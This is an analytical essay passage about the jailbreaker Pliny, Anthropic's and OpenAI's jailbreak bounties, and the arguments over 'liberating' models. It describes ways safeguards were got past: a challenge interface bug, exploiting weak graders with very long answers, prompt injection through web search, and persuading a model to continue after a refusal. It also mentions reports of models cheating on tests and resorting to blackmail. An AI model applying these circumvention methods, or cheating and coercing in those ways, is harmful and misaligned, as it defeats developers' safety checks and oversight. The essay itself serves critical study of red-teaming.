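Confidentiality is awkward for BT6, which advertises "radical transparency". "We're open source up until we can't be," John V said. According to him, companies tend to ask BT6 to test a new system under a contract that forbids the group to talk about it, then lose interest when BT6 asks to publish the data. If the group must then accept secrecy or lose access to the newest technology, it accepts secrecy.

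BT6 strongly prefers openness but will give it up for interesting work. John V complained that everyone wants the group to be their "little dirty secret". Neither the clients nor the fees are disclosed, so client work does little for BT6's public reputation, and the group relies on Pliny's free jailbreaks for advertising.

### Anthropic's public challenge

Pliny took a harder line with Anthropic in February 2025. The company had built the classifiers described earlier and wanted outsiders to attack them.

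Nobody had found a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's earlier private bounty. Anthropic counted 183 active participants over the two months, each of whom had sent at least 15 queries and been blocked by the classifiers at least three times. But they were attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. The public challenge used an updated version that refused only slightly more often than an unguarded model, so it was a better test of something Anthropic might sell.

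The challenge opened on 3 February and was due to run for a week. Anyone could try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one per level. An automated grader compared each submitted answer with one from a model without safeguards, and the participant passed if the two shared enough detail. The challenge offered no prize money at first.

Pliny joined on the first day and had passed about four levels when, by their account, the page stopped showing new questions. Pliny kept resubmitting their previous answer to the grader, and each submission moved them up a level until they reached the message for people who had finished. They posted a video of this and explained what had happened.

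VentureBeat independently supports the main point. It reported on the day the challenge opened that an interface bug had let testers, including Pliny, move up through the levels without jailbreaking the model. Pliny says Anthropic then announced that it had fixed the bug, that its servers showed no winner yet, and that people were welcome to try again. Pliny was back at the beginning. In its own account of the results, Anthropic discusses grader errors but doesn't mention the interface bug.

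Neither side claims that Pliny really passed the last four levels. Pliny had a fair complaint, since a bug in Anthropic's software had wiped out their progress, but they hadn't done what the challenge asked.

Rather than start again, Pliny asked what participants would get out of it and whether Anthropic would publish the data it was "farming from the community for free". Pliny told Latent Space that they expected the company to answer with a bounty. On 5 February, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Pliny later remembered the offer as $20,000 or $30,000, which is consistent with the two prizes' total of $30,000. The timing makes it plausible that Pliny's complaint helped bring about the prizes, but other people on X were also criticising the challenge, and Anthropic didn't say why it had added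 the prizes.

Pliny said they would take part only if Anthropic published the data. The company didn't, so Pliny stayed out.

#### The results

No participant passed all eight levels during the first five days. On 9 February, Anthropic researcher Jan Leike announced that someone had passed them all, but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak (The Decoder, 2025). By the end of the challenge, four participants had passed every level. Valen Tagliabue was the first, and another, the two-person team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, won the prize for a universal jailbreak.

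Hunter Senft-Grupp also passed, with a method that Anthropic considered borderline. It needed substantial changes for some questions, and on the last one Senft-Grupp had to feed the model parts of the answer. Andres Aldana passed without a universal method. Anthropic had not promised either of them anything but decided to pay both, which brought the total to $55,000. HackerOne, the bounty company that helped run the event, gives the same total in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*.

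How Anthropic divided the money is less clear. Under the published rules, Tagliabue should have received $10,000. But a few months later, Yanni's *NEW*, a newsletter announcing another jailbreaking contest, put Tagliabue's winnings at $23,000. Anthropic may have added to the original prize.

#### Was the judging fair?

One of the Latent Space hosts felt that Anthropic had changed the rules midway by requiring the same jailbreak on all eight levels. That criticism is weak, because VentureBeat had described the requirement on the first day. Pliny raised a better objection by asking what "one jailbreak" means when the questions change and the attack takes several messages. Senft-Grupp's result shows this was a real difficulty, since Anthropic had to decide how much someone could alter a method before it counted as a different one.

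Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI, made a related criticism of the earlier private bounty. He was disappointed that it counted only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps. The $10,000 prize in the public challenge partly addressed this criticism, since the winner could use a different jailbreak on each level, but someone who passed seven levels still got nothing.

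Pliny also called the automated grader "very buggy" and said it wrongly passed some answers and wrongly failed others, but gave no examples or numbers on the podcast. Anthropic found that the grader had refused to mark about 1% of submissions, rising to 10% on the fourth question. It calculated that rerunning the grader would have changed the result for 0.26% of all submissions. This suggests that random errors were rare, but the check would miss mistakes that the grader makes consistently.

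There is some reason to take the complaint seriously. VentureBeat reported that most red teamers in the private bounty exploited Anthropic's grading instead of simply getting past the defences. Some, for instance, got the model to produce very long answers in the hope that these would contain enough of the right details. The researchers concluded that the grading was weaker than the safeguards.

#### What the participants earned

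The 339 people who passed at least one level spent an estimated 3,700 hours on the challenge, so the $55,000 comes to about $15 an hour. All 13,960 people who tried it together spent more than 10,000 hours, which lowers the figure to less than $5.50 an hour. But four entries shared all the money, and almost everyone earned nothing.

Pliny reasonably asked what participants would get in return. Anthropic received more than 800,000 conversations that it could use to improve a commercial product, for much less than it would have cost to hire people for the same number of hours. But nobody had to take part, and many people probably did it for fun.

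### How turning down money can raise a reputation

Pliny's followers can't see the contracts Pliny signs, and anyone can claim to care about openness. Publicly passing up a chance at prize money is more convincing because it means giving up possible winnings. This matters especially to people who suspect that AI companies win over their critics by paying them, and so value a jailbreaker who seems hard to buy.

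The refusal soon became one of Pliny's credentials. Latent Space's description of its December 2025 episode mentions "turning down" Anthropic's challenge in the same sentence as jailbreaking every frontier model. It omits that Pliny entered the challenge on the first day and got about halfway, which makes Pliny look more independent.

Pliny probably gave up less by refusing than it seems, because their chance of winning was small, judging by how few people finished. Continuing also risked a public failure, which would have damaged their reputation for breaking everything.

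None of this makes the refusal insincere. By Pliny's account, they asked about the data before anyone offered money. They also set the same condition in another case, and the other side accepted it.

HackAPrompt 2.0 was a 2025 contest run by Learn Prompting, which teaches people to write prompts. At the launch, Yanni announced more than $100,000 in prizes. A track on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive hazards had a $50,000 prize pool, and another on AI agents and other subjects had $60,000. Competitors could win $500 for the shortest successful prompt, but lost the money if someone then submitted a shorter one. There were also prizes for the funniest and strangest jailbreaks.

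HackAPrompt 2.0 included a track named after Pliny. Pliny told Latent Space that their only condition was that the dataset be open source, and that a large amount of data had since come out. Whether Pliny received a fee is not public. Even without one, the organisers could attract Pliny's followers, and Pliny got a contest under their own name and a set of attacks that anyone could study.

Pliny lent their name to the contest, whose main sponsor was OpenAI, only months after refusing to continue with Anthropic's. This suggests that they objected to Anthropic keeping the data rather than to company money in general.

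Pliny says that getting wealthy "was never the goal". They told the podcast that they had faced plenty of temptation over the previous couple of years and saw themselves as a steward of the work. Their free prompts and their refusal in February 2025 are consistent with this. Accepting grants and contracts is too, since someone can need an income without wanting to be rich. Outsiders can't test the claim any further without knowing what Pliny earns or which offers Pliny has turned down.

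### The OpenAI ban

OpenAI banned Pliny's account in 2025 and later restored it. A year before the ban, when Pliny had received only warnings, they told VentureBeat that most companies probably realised public red teaming was a service to them.

Under its rules, OpenAI may prohibit attempts to get around its safeguards and may revoke access to its services. Pliny is famous for publishing ways around those safeguards, so their access to ChatGPT has always depended on OpenAI tolerating them. Restoring the account shows that OpenAI was willing to tolerate them again, but it doesn't protect Pliny from another ban.

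Losing an account matters most on the day a new model launches, because a jailbreaker who can't log in may miss the chance to be first, even if the company lets them back a few days later. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep using it whatever the developer thinks of them.

OpenAI has several kinds of power over Pliny's work. It makes some of the models Pliny attacks, has paid them for contract work, and can close their account. In its own bounty programmes, it also decides whether a submission counts as a jailbreak and whether a partial success earns any money. Anthropic had similar power in the February challenge, where it chose the questions, built the grader and decided which methods were universal. It generously paid two people who hadn't qualified for a prize, but they had no right to the money.

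An independent grant can pay Pliny's bills if the companies stop offering contracts, but it can't give Pliny access to a closed model.

Fame may help more, because a ban on someone with more than 100,000 followers attracts attention that a ban on an unknown user wouldn't, which gives a company a reason to reconsider. It is not known whether this influenced OpenAI's decision to restore the account, which could also have resulted from an ordinary review.

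### What bug bounties pay

The top advertised reward for a jailbreak has more than tripled in about two years. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 when it announced its private bounty in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to get all ten of its biological and chemical safety questions answered with a single prompt. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000.

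OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize at $25,000 but cut the number of questions to five. A winning prompt had to work from the start of a new chat without setting off the moderation system. The terms replaced the fixed prize for using several prompts with smaller awards at the company's discretion. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the bounty into a continuing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

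| Programme | Top reward | What a single method had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, private, 2024 | $15,000 | Answer ten questions |
| Anthropic, public, February 2025 | $20,000 | Answer eight questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, August 2025 | $25,000 | Answer ten questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | Answer five questions |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, July 2026 | $50,000 | Pass OpenAI's set biosafety challenge |

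These amounts look generous only if the search succeeds, and most searches fail, including all those in the bounty before Claude Fable 5's launch. The one universal jailbreak that testers found against Anthropic's newer classifier design took 100 hours. At that pace, a $50,000 reward would come to $500 an hour, but participants can't know in advance whether they will earn anything.

Bounties also come with conditions that suit some people better than others. OpenAI chooses participants from those who apply, and many programmes require an NDA. Anthropic has used a later bounty to test classifiers before releasing them, which let participants attack a system the public hadn't seen. This early access is more valuable to someone who wants to learn than to someone who needs to show followers what they have done.

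Most day-one jailbreaks wouldn't qualify for these rewards because they don't get the model to answer the required set of biology questions. A screenshot of a model swearing or describing how to make an illegal drug may still do very well on X.

Companies may start to pay for a wider range of findings. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Anthropic planned a programme on HackerOne where researchers could submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The company was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score the severity of jailbreaks. The score would reflect how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities, across how many tasks, how easily someone could weaponise it, and how easy it is to discover. Companies could use such a score to offer smaller bounties for less serious jailbreaks, instead of paying only for universal ones.

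For a skilled jailbreaker without an audience, bounties and contests are already the more obvious way to earn money. Tagliabue, who had a background in psychology and biology, won the first HackAPrompt before winning the $23,000 from Anthropic's challenge. Pliny, who has an audience, earns nothing directly from posting a jailbreak on X, but the post reaches the people who give grants and hire BT6, while a bounty report may reach only the company that paid for it.

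## The argument for "liberating" models and the replies to it

When Latent Space asked whether "liberating" models was just a party trick, Pliny answered that it was central to their work and what motivated them. The case for "liberating" models includes several separate claims. One is that users have a right to information that models withhold. Another is that safeguards make models less capable and don't stop serious attackers, who can switch to another model. The others are that breaking models in public makes people safer, and that the models themselves are in chains, which could one day set them against us. Someone can accept some of these claims without accepting them all, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

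### The right to information

In a podcast interview from 10 December, published in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), Pliny said that information "wants to be free" and probably should be in most cases, with perhaps a few exceptions. They objected to AI companies deciding what is moral and what is safe.

Pliny's best example is the system prompt. They pointed out that more than a billion people now use chatbots and that many let the answers guide their decisions. Pliny argued that these people deserve an "ingredient list" of the instructions behind the answers, which CL4R1T4S is meant to provide. It is hard to see whom this harms, and Anthropic already publishes part of this list for Claude.

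The argument is weaker for instructions on making a weapon. By allowing a few exceptions, Pliny accepts that some answers should stay blocked, so the disagreement is about which answers to block and who should decide. Pliny is right that a handful of private companies now decide this for a very large number of people. But publishing a universal jailbreak removes the limits on many subjects at once, possibly including Pliny's exceptions, without setting better ones.

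Jeff Jarvis, a journalism professor and one of the show's hosts, offered a parallel from 1470s Italy, where a Latin translator took offence at a version of the original Pliny's work and demanded that the Pope have all printing censored before it left the press. The jailbreaker Pliny called this a perfect analogy. But a press only copies existing text, while a chatbot can write new text, adapt it to the reader's equipment and explain what went wrong, which is the kind of help an untrained person needs when attempting something dangerous.

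Pliny would rather prevent harm in the physical world. They told TWiT that the way to stop people making methamphetamine is to restrict sales of the cold medicine used to make it, as governments already do. This can work when a crime needs an ingredient that somebody can control. But Pliny has said that people could use an unguarded model to make malware, which requires only a computer.

### What safeguards cost

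Pliny says layers of safeguards "lobotomize" models. They told Latent Space that developers who care less about safeguards seem to get better benchmark scores for the size of their models. Pliny didn't name the developers or give any scores, and differences in data, methods and computing power could also explain better results.

A safeguard can make a model less useful by blocking harmless requests or by making the model worse at the tasks it still accepts.

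Models do block harmless questions. Pliny told TWiT about someone they believed was a university chemistry professor, who ran a nonprofit for AI research agents. This person had stopped using Claude because its classifier kept refusing harmless questions. Pliny jailbroke the model to get the information. A commenter on *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* (2026), a post by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, complained that Fable 5 had switched them to a weaker model for asking about placebos.

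Sharma and colleagues found that the updated version of Anthropic's earlier classifiers increased refusals of Claude's ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. Most users would barely notice the extra refusals, but they aren't spread evenly, and a chemist may run into the filter every day.

Neither figure shows that Claude had become less capable. A classifier can block an answer but can't make the main model worse at chemistry. Training a model to refuse does change the model, but the professor's case suggests that this doesn't destroy its knowledge. Pliny could get the answer because, as they put it, "It's there," and a jailbreak can only bring out abilities that training has left in place.

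Davies reports that in a competition AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan, models that scored higher on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, tended to be slightly harder to break. If safeguards seriously damaged models' abilities, the best-defended models should tend to score lower. Safeguards could still cause a smaller loss, since the comparison didn't include the same models without them. GPQA also doesn't measure creativity, which Pliny thinks safeguards harm too.

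### Are safeguards futile?

Pliny has argued since 2024 that safeguards are mostly futile. In December 2025, TWiT asked Pliny whether there was any AI they couldn't jailbreak. Pliny answered "Not yet" and said it had been "day one every time".

Even if that is true, jailbreaks can still differ in how much work they take and how much they get out of the model. Davies compares two models released six months apart. The AISI team broke the first in about ten minutes, using a jailbreak that was already public. The second took more than seven hours, about forty times as long. Davies attributes the difference to targeted investment by the companies, for example in classifiers and extra training, and sees little sign that models become robust just by getting smarter.

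In its notes on the December episode, Latent Space summed up its guests' view of guardrails as "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but achieve nothing. Guardrails that slow a skilled team down by a factor of forty do achieve something, though that figure comes from only two models and one team, and Davies calls time a rough measure.

Davies also supports part of Pliny's view. AISI's attacks have grown more sophisticated as defences have improved, and Davies thinks developers are a long way from solving the problem. Pliny told TWiT that models trained on their prompts had become a little harder to break with a single message, though some rewording and a few extra steps usually worked.

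The value of a seven-hour delay depends on the attacker. Someone with a passing urge and no special skill will probably give up. A well-funded group can keep trying for seven hours, or seven hundred, although a long series of blocked attempts gives the company more chances to notice the account.

### Switching to another model

Pliny also argues that safeguards are futile because a seasoned attacker who meets a strong one will "very quickly just switch models", as they told Latent Space. The attacker may not need an open-weight model, because Davies found that one company's latest model might take 30 minutes to break and another's five hours.

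Pliny said on TWiT that if they were a malicious actor and a lab managed to block most jailbreaks, they would fine-tune an open-weight model instead. Fine-tuning means training a model further on examples of the task they wanted done. They added that the situation might be different if the labs were far enough ahead of open models to keep control.

By late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest closed ones. A safeguard on a closed model therefore adds little protection against things open models can already do, which probably include much of what appears in launch-day screenshots. Safeguards are more useful against new abilities, such as finding software flaws that no earlier model could, because they give defenders those months to prepare.

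Anthropic itself made a version of Pliny's argument in June 2026, when it said that the vulnerabilities Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. Mowshowitz agreed and named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as one that could. A commenter replied that the demonstration still showed the safeguards had failed, and that an attacker could use the same technique to look for flaws that other models would miss. The commenter was right, and the same reply applies to Pliny's argument, because an attacker who needs the strongest model can't get the same help from a weaker one.

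The switching argument also weakens the claim about users' rights. If open models are nearly as good, law-abiding people can switch to them as well, so they lose little when Claude refuses.

### Public jailbreaking as a service

Pliny has long described public jailbreaking as a service to AI companies, and by December 2025 they were calling their work "danger research". They told TWiT that they aim to map as quickly as possible what models can do, including the capabilities nobody likes, and then to reduce harm in the physical world. Pliny argues that the labs have too few researchers to do this alone, and that even well-known outsiders struggle to get access to models without safeguards.

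John V made the case to Latent Space by comparing the companies to builders of Formula One cars and hackers to the drivers, who push the cars to their limits while keeping them on the track.

Some evidence supports this. AISI's ten-minute jailbreak used a method that someone had already posted publicly, which saved the government's testers time.

Launch-day posts are less useful for finding unknown dangers. When TWiT asked Pliny how they know a jailbreak has worked, Pliny said they like to ask for a methamphetamine recipe because they can quickly recognise a correct one. This is a sensible way to check whether a safeguard has failed, but the recipe is already known, so a developer learns nothing from it about how the model might behave unexpectedly.

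Pliny's longer sessions have sometimes revealed stranger behaviour. Around mid-2024, they were red teaming a voice model when it began repeating, with wild changes of tone, that it was trapped and wanted them to feel its pain. Pliny found this disturbing and connects it with "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions that develop or worsen during conversations with chatbots. A company selling a voice model to the public would want to know about such an episode.

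### Models as captives

Pliny sees the possibility that a model might be trapped as more than a product fault. In 2024 they told VentureBeat that removing the "chains" would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely. They told Latent Space that people and models were heading for a symbiosis in which the freedom of one would be reflected in the other.

The voice model's words are weak evidence that anything was suffering. Language models learn from human writing, which includes many accounts of prisoners and stories about machines that beg for release. Pliny's methods also push a model away from its usual assistant persona. Pliny compared these exchanges to a "funhouse of mirrors", which suggests that the model's replies partly reflect the user's input.

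Future models might still have interests that deserve respect, but a jailbreak wouldn't necessarily serve them. If a model trained to refuse had preferences, it might prefer to refuse, and tricking it into complying would override that preference. A jailbreak also leaves the model on the company's servers, under the same restrictions in everyone else's conversations. As for the predicted conflict, Pliny offered no evidence in these interviews that safeguards make a model more likely to become hostile.

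People who worry about how companies treat models can ask for measures that don't require removing safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has committed to preserving its models' weights, the parameters that make up a trained model, for as long as the company exists. In *AI 141*, a post in his regular series on AI, Mowshowitz called this an important step but said there was much more to do.

### What people who attack models say about their motives

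*Summon a Demon and Bind it* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) is based on interviews with 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT appeared and several months before Pliny started.

The researchers first approached the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. The group included staff from Microsoft and Google, academics, an artist and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. Nearly all were men. The researchers approached twelve people who weren't, and four agreed to talk.

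They used grounded theory, a method that builds an explanation from interviews instead of testing a hypothesis chosen in advance. They recorded almost 27 hours of video, put 265 different labels on more than 2,000 passages, and grouped the labels into categories. They stopped recruiting when further interviews added little to the categories. They gave rough quantities instead of exact counts because their aim was to find the range of motives.

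More than half of the interviewees attacked models simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose?" one of them asked. Curiosity was another common motive, and one person described spending an hour or two on a question they hadn't meant to pursue. Between seven and thirteen people said they were also worried about the harm models could do. A similar number mentioned the social credit from adding something useful to a discussion or getting attention online. One had written a post that reached about 100,000 people. Some attacked models as part of their job, and another wanted to be hired to do it.

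The main motives that Inie and colleagues identified include neither a right to information nor freedom for the models. They used "censorship" as a label but left it outside the main categories. The interviewees most often described a model as a fortress, with walls to get around. Those who described it as a captive or servant mostly talked about controlling it. One spoke of subjugating the models, then asked not to be named as the source of the remark.

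Pliny's personal reasons would fit easily into these interviews. Pliny dislikes being told no, and told Latent Space that the contest with defenders was fun. Pliny's public statements differ from the interviews in their political argument.

The comparison has limits. Inie and colleagues recruited people who posted openly, and acknowledge that interviewees were unlikely to confess to a crime. Interviewees may also have found it easier to admit to having fun than to wanting fame. The scene was also tiny; one interviewee estimated that at most a dozen people were active on Twitter. Talk of liberation may have become more common later, as companies added safeguards and more people ran into them.

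### How opposing camps use the same jailbreaks

Yudkowsky's remark about Pliny in January 2025 was an argument about control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, has since made the point as a policy argument. Its memo *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* lists jailbreaks found within hours of release, along with cases of models cheating on tests and resorting to blackmail in experiments.

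The memo overstates how easy jailbreaks are when it claims that "just a few words" can jailbreak every AI to date. AISI's specialists needed seven hours to jailbreak one model. The memo's broader point is reasonable. If training can't guarantee refusals, it may not guarantee any other behaviour that developers try to instil. But jailbreaks are at best indirect evidence about MIRI's main fear, a superintelligent AI that escapes everyone's control, because a jailbroken model is doing what its user asked.

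Guillaume Verdon is a founder of effective accelerationism, a movement for faster AI development. He has used the same record as evidence that safety research has failed. That goes too far, because targeted work by the companies has made some jailbreaks much slower to find. Jailbreaks also don't test all safety research. According to Latent Space, Pliny and John V themselves see promise in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model.

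In June 2026, the US government treated a jailbreak as a reason to restrict access. David Sacks said that Anthropic had a responsibility to patch the flaw Amazon had reported. Mowshowitz, who took this to be the administration's official account, replied that no usable language model can be free of such flaws, so the government should have asked how serious this one was.

The order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to check citizenship, so it shut off Fable 5 for everyone. Willison, who had a script querying the model about once a minute, lost access at 6:59 p.m. Pacific time on 12 June. This is a serious drawback of publicising jailbreaks for anyone who wants models to be more open, because officials who learn that a safeguard has failed may decide that nobody should have the model.

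Yudkowsky asked people to stop tweeting that he must be celebrating the shutdown. He said he cared about where things would end up a year later, which was hard to know on the first day.

Yudkowsky and Verdon can both be right that safeguards keep failing. They disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous enough to stop, and getting a chatbot to produce a drug recipe can't settle that question.

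### How the cause helps Pliny's reputation

Pliny is an OpenAI customer who keeps breaking the company's terms of service. Calling this liberation presents it as standing up for the public against powerful companies. Pliny told TWiT that they see themselves as a white hat but "serve the people first", and that the labs might sometimes consider them a grey hat, a hacker who breaks rules without meaning harm.

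Some listeners have taken up this view. After the interview, the main host, Leo Laporte, said he saw nothing wrong with Pliny's work "and everything right with it". In *elder-plinius*, Downes (2025) asked whether guardrails censor both the AI and its users. In June 2026, a commenter on Schneier's security blog post *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) called Pliny "a wandering Diogenes", after the Greek philosopher who mocked the powerful.

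These people sound more like supporters than spectators, who may enjoy a jailbreak and forget about it until the next launch. Supporters have a reason to send in leaked system prompts, donate money or complain when a company bans Pliny, even in a month with no new model to break.

People can benefit from beliefs they sincerely hold, and Pliny has been consistent. They were arguing for removing restrictions on models in May 2024, a year before the Andreessen Horowitz grant and Time's list. Their position has also had a downside for them, since by their own account companies have banned them a few times.

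The cause also makes a trivial jailbreak look more important. A recipe that anyone could find in a library isn't an impressive leak, but extracting it works as a protest if it shows that someone has overcome the company's refusal.

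## How the race to be first selects models and techniques

Economists have measured how racing to be first affects the quality of scientists' work. Nobody seems to have gathered similar data on jailbreakers, so the research on scientists is the best available guide to how a reward for being first might affect jailbreaking.

### Priority in science

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists who publish a discovery give up nearly every claim to own it. Anyone may use it, and the discoverer keeps only the recognition for having made it. Only one person or team can be first, so scientists compete hard for that recognition and sometimes fight over it, as Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz did over calculus. Pliny's position is similar, since anyone can copy their prompts and Pliny keeps only the credit.

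Competition of this kind can speed up discovery but also make people careless. Charles Darwin complained that the custom of naming a species after whoever discovered it first put "a premium on hasty and careless work".

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein turned this complaint into a testable theory. In *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), two scientists have the same idea, and neither can see the other's progress. Each decides how much to spend on starting the project and how long to work on it before publishing. Extra time improves the result, but it also gives the rival more chance to publish first and take the larger share of the credit.

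When a scientist is more likely to face a rival on the same project, both publish sooner and their work gets worse. Promising projects attract more investment, which makes a rival more likely. The theory therefore predicts that scientists do their most hurried work on the most important questions. The pressure is greatest when the winner takes most of the credit and when rivals start at about the same time. Jailbreakers can start at nearly the same time when a model launches, because the developer usually gives thousands of potential attackers access on the same day.

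Hill and Stein tested the theory in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The field has objective measures of quality, such as how fine a detail the experimental data can show. The database calculates or checks these measures itself, so researchers can't inflate their own scores. Hill and Stein estimated how promising each protein had looked from facts researchers would have known before starting, such as which organism it came from and how many papers already discussed it.

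Researchers working on promising proteins (the 90th percentile of this scale) were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those working on less promising ones (the 10th percentile). They also finished more than two months sooner, and their structures were about 0.7 standard deviations worse. A drop of that size would move a structure of average quality down to roughly the bottom quarter.

Hill and Stein also tested whether promising proteins have poorer structures because they are harder to work on. They looked at structural genomics groups, which receive public money to solve a wide variety of structures and care less about publishing first. Only about 20% of these groups' structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of everyone else's. The link between promise and poor quality was weaker in these groups, as expected if racing is the cause. In a survey experiment across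 several sciences, researchers also worked faster and made fewer quality checks when they believed a project was very competitive.

Later teams repaired most of the damage by solving the same structures again, at an estimated cost of $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. Jailbreaking has no obvious equivalent to this repeat work. By the time somebody could repeat a launch-day test properly, the developer may have changed the safeguards, and few people would still be interested in the result.

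### What coming second costs

Being first matters less if the runner-up does nearly as well. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) measured this gap using 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which separate teams had finished the same structure before any of them published it.

The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winner, which left it with about 44% of the two papers' combined total. The gap shrank to 4% once Hill and Stein controlled for the journals that accepted the papers, which suggests that editors care more than readers about who was first. Reporters play a similar role in jailbreaking, since they have little reason to write about the second person to break a model.

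Reputation also affected citations. When a well-known laboratory beat a little-known one, it got 65% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one got only 46%. If jailbreaking works the same way, Pliny could come second and still get more attention than a little-known jailbreaker who beat them. Pliny would then have less need to hurry than a newcomer, but Pliny's reputation depends on speed.

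Scientists also overestimate both the chance of being beaten to publication and the penalty for it. The 822 researchers whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected a losing paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner. They put the chance of a rival beating them between submission and publication at 27%, when the real figure was about 3%. People act on the losses they expect, so jailbreakers may also be rushing to avoid a penalty that is smaller than they think.

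### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a jailbreaker has a promising prompt ready when a new model comes out and must decide how many hours, t, to spend testing it before posting. The chance that no rival has posted by then is e^(-λt), where 1/λ is the average wait for a rival's post. The testing persuades a share 1 - e^(-μt) of the audience, and a larger μ means that the evidence builds up faster. If only the first post earns anything, the expected reward is:

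e^(-λt) × (1 - e^(-μt))

Each extra hour persuades more people but makes it likelier that a rival has already posted. The reward is highest at:

t = (1/μ) ln(1 + μ/λ)

Suppose rivals take 6 hours on average (1/λ = 6) and 1/μ is 12 hours. The best time to post is then after 4.9 hours, with a third of the audience persuaded. If rivals become twice as fast, the best time falls to 2.7 hours and the share persuaded to 20%. The jailbreaker then tests for just over half as long and is still slightly less likely to be first.

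| Invented case | Best time to post | Audience persuaded | Chance of being first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals take 6 hours on average | 4.9 hours | 33% | 44% |
| Rivals take 3 hours on average | 2.7 hours | 20% | 41% |
| No rivals, but interest fades | 13.2 hours | 67% | 100% |
| Rivals take 6 hours and interest fades | 4.0 hours | 29% | 51% |

In the cases where interest fades, a post made t hours after launch is worth e^(-t/24) times what it would have been worth at launch, or about 37% after a full day. In these cases, even a jailbreaker with no rivals should stop testing after about 13 hours. Fading interest alone may therefore make a jailbreaker hurry.

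Runners-up usually get something. If they keep a share s of what the winner would have earned with the same evidence, the expected reward becomes:

(1 - e^(-μt)) × (s + (1 - s)e^(-λt))

Someone who tests for a very long time persuades everybody but almost certainly comes second, and so earns s. With 6-hour rivals and no fading, hurrying beats this only if s is below 1/5. If x stands for e^(-μt), then e^(-λt) is x², because λ is twice μ here, and hurrying is better if (1 - s)x(1 - x) is greater than s for some x. The product x(1 - x) is never more than 1/4, so (1 - s)/4 must be greater than s, which means s is less than 1/5.

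If rivals take 3 hours, the limit drops to just under one tenth. Faster rivals make people who stay in the race more careless, but they also give a careful tester more reason to drop out.

A scientist whose paper gets 21% fewer citations than the winner's keeps a share of 0.79, and even the loss that scientists expect would leave 0.41, still well above one fifth. If jailbreakers who came second kept as large a share as structural biologists do, patience would be the better choice under the invented numbers, before accounting for fading interest. The real share for jailbreakers is unknown, but it is probably lower because a second screenshot of the same broken model isn't news.

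The same pattern can appear without jailbreakers working out equations before they post. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021), simulated scientists don't plan ahead, and the habits that earn the most rewards spread through the population. Rewarding priority led to smaller samples and less reliable research. The effect was weaker when runners-up got more credit or when each study required more setup. Newcomers to jailbreaking could similarly learn to post early by copying the people who get attention.

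### Announcements that reached the press

The table includes launches by large developers if a published account gives the jailbreak's timing and the kind of output shown. It also includes GPT-6 Astra, a major launch that seems to have had no press report of a day-one jailbreak.

| Model | Time from release to announcement | Broad technique | What the post showed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
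| GPT-4o, May 2024 | About 4 hours | Template in a single message | Explicit lyrics and an attempted X-ray diagnosis | VentureBeat interviewed Pliny |
| Qwen 2.5-Max, early 2025 | One day | Prompt injection through web search | Obscene song lyrics | The Stack wrote about it the following week |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Under two days | Persuading the model to continue after a refusal | Screenshots on cybersecurity, explosives and other subjects | Foreign-language press within three days of launch |
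| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None found for a jailbreak |

All three jailbreaks are Pliny's, and Anthropic disputes the one of Fable 5. The Stack, a technology news site, treated the attack on Alibaba's Qwen model only as a claim. Security companies such as NeuralTrust have been about as quick as Pliny.

Press coverage is a poor measure of how many people saw each post. VentureBeat did not report views or likes for the GPT-4o jailbreak, and reporters may never cover a post that circulates widely among followers on X.

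These cases can't show that most jailbreakers hurry, because someone who posted three weeks after a launch would be unlikely to make the news. Failed attempts also go unseen, so if fifty people attack a model on launch day and one succeeds, the public sees only the success. Pliny's remark that it had been "day one every time" has the same limitation, because followers see only the jailbreaks Pliny posts. A fair test would start from a complete list of releases, chosen before anyone knew the results, and record what happened to each one.

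The cases are more useful for looking at which models jailbreakers choose, which methods they use and what they decide to show.

### Famous models before obscure ones

Hill and Stein's theory predicts that the best-known models attract the most attackers. Every model in the table came from a large company, but this only weakly supports the prediction. Reporters are more likely to cover a jailbreak of ChatGPT than one of a little-known model, so the table might look the same even if jailbreakers chose their targets at random.

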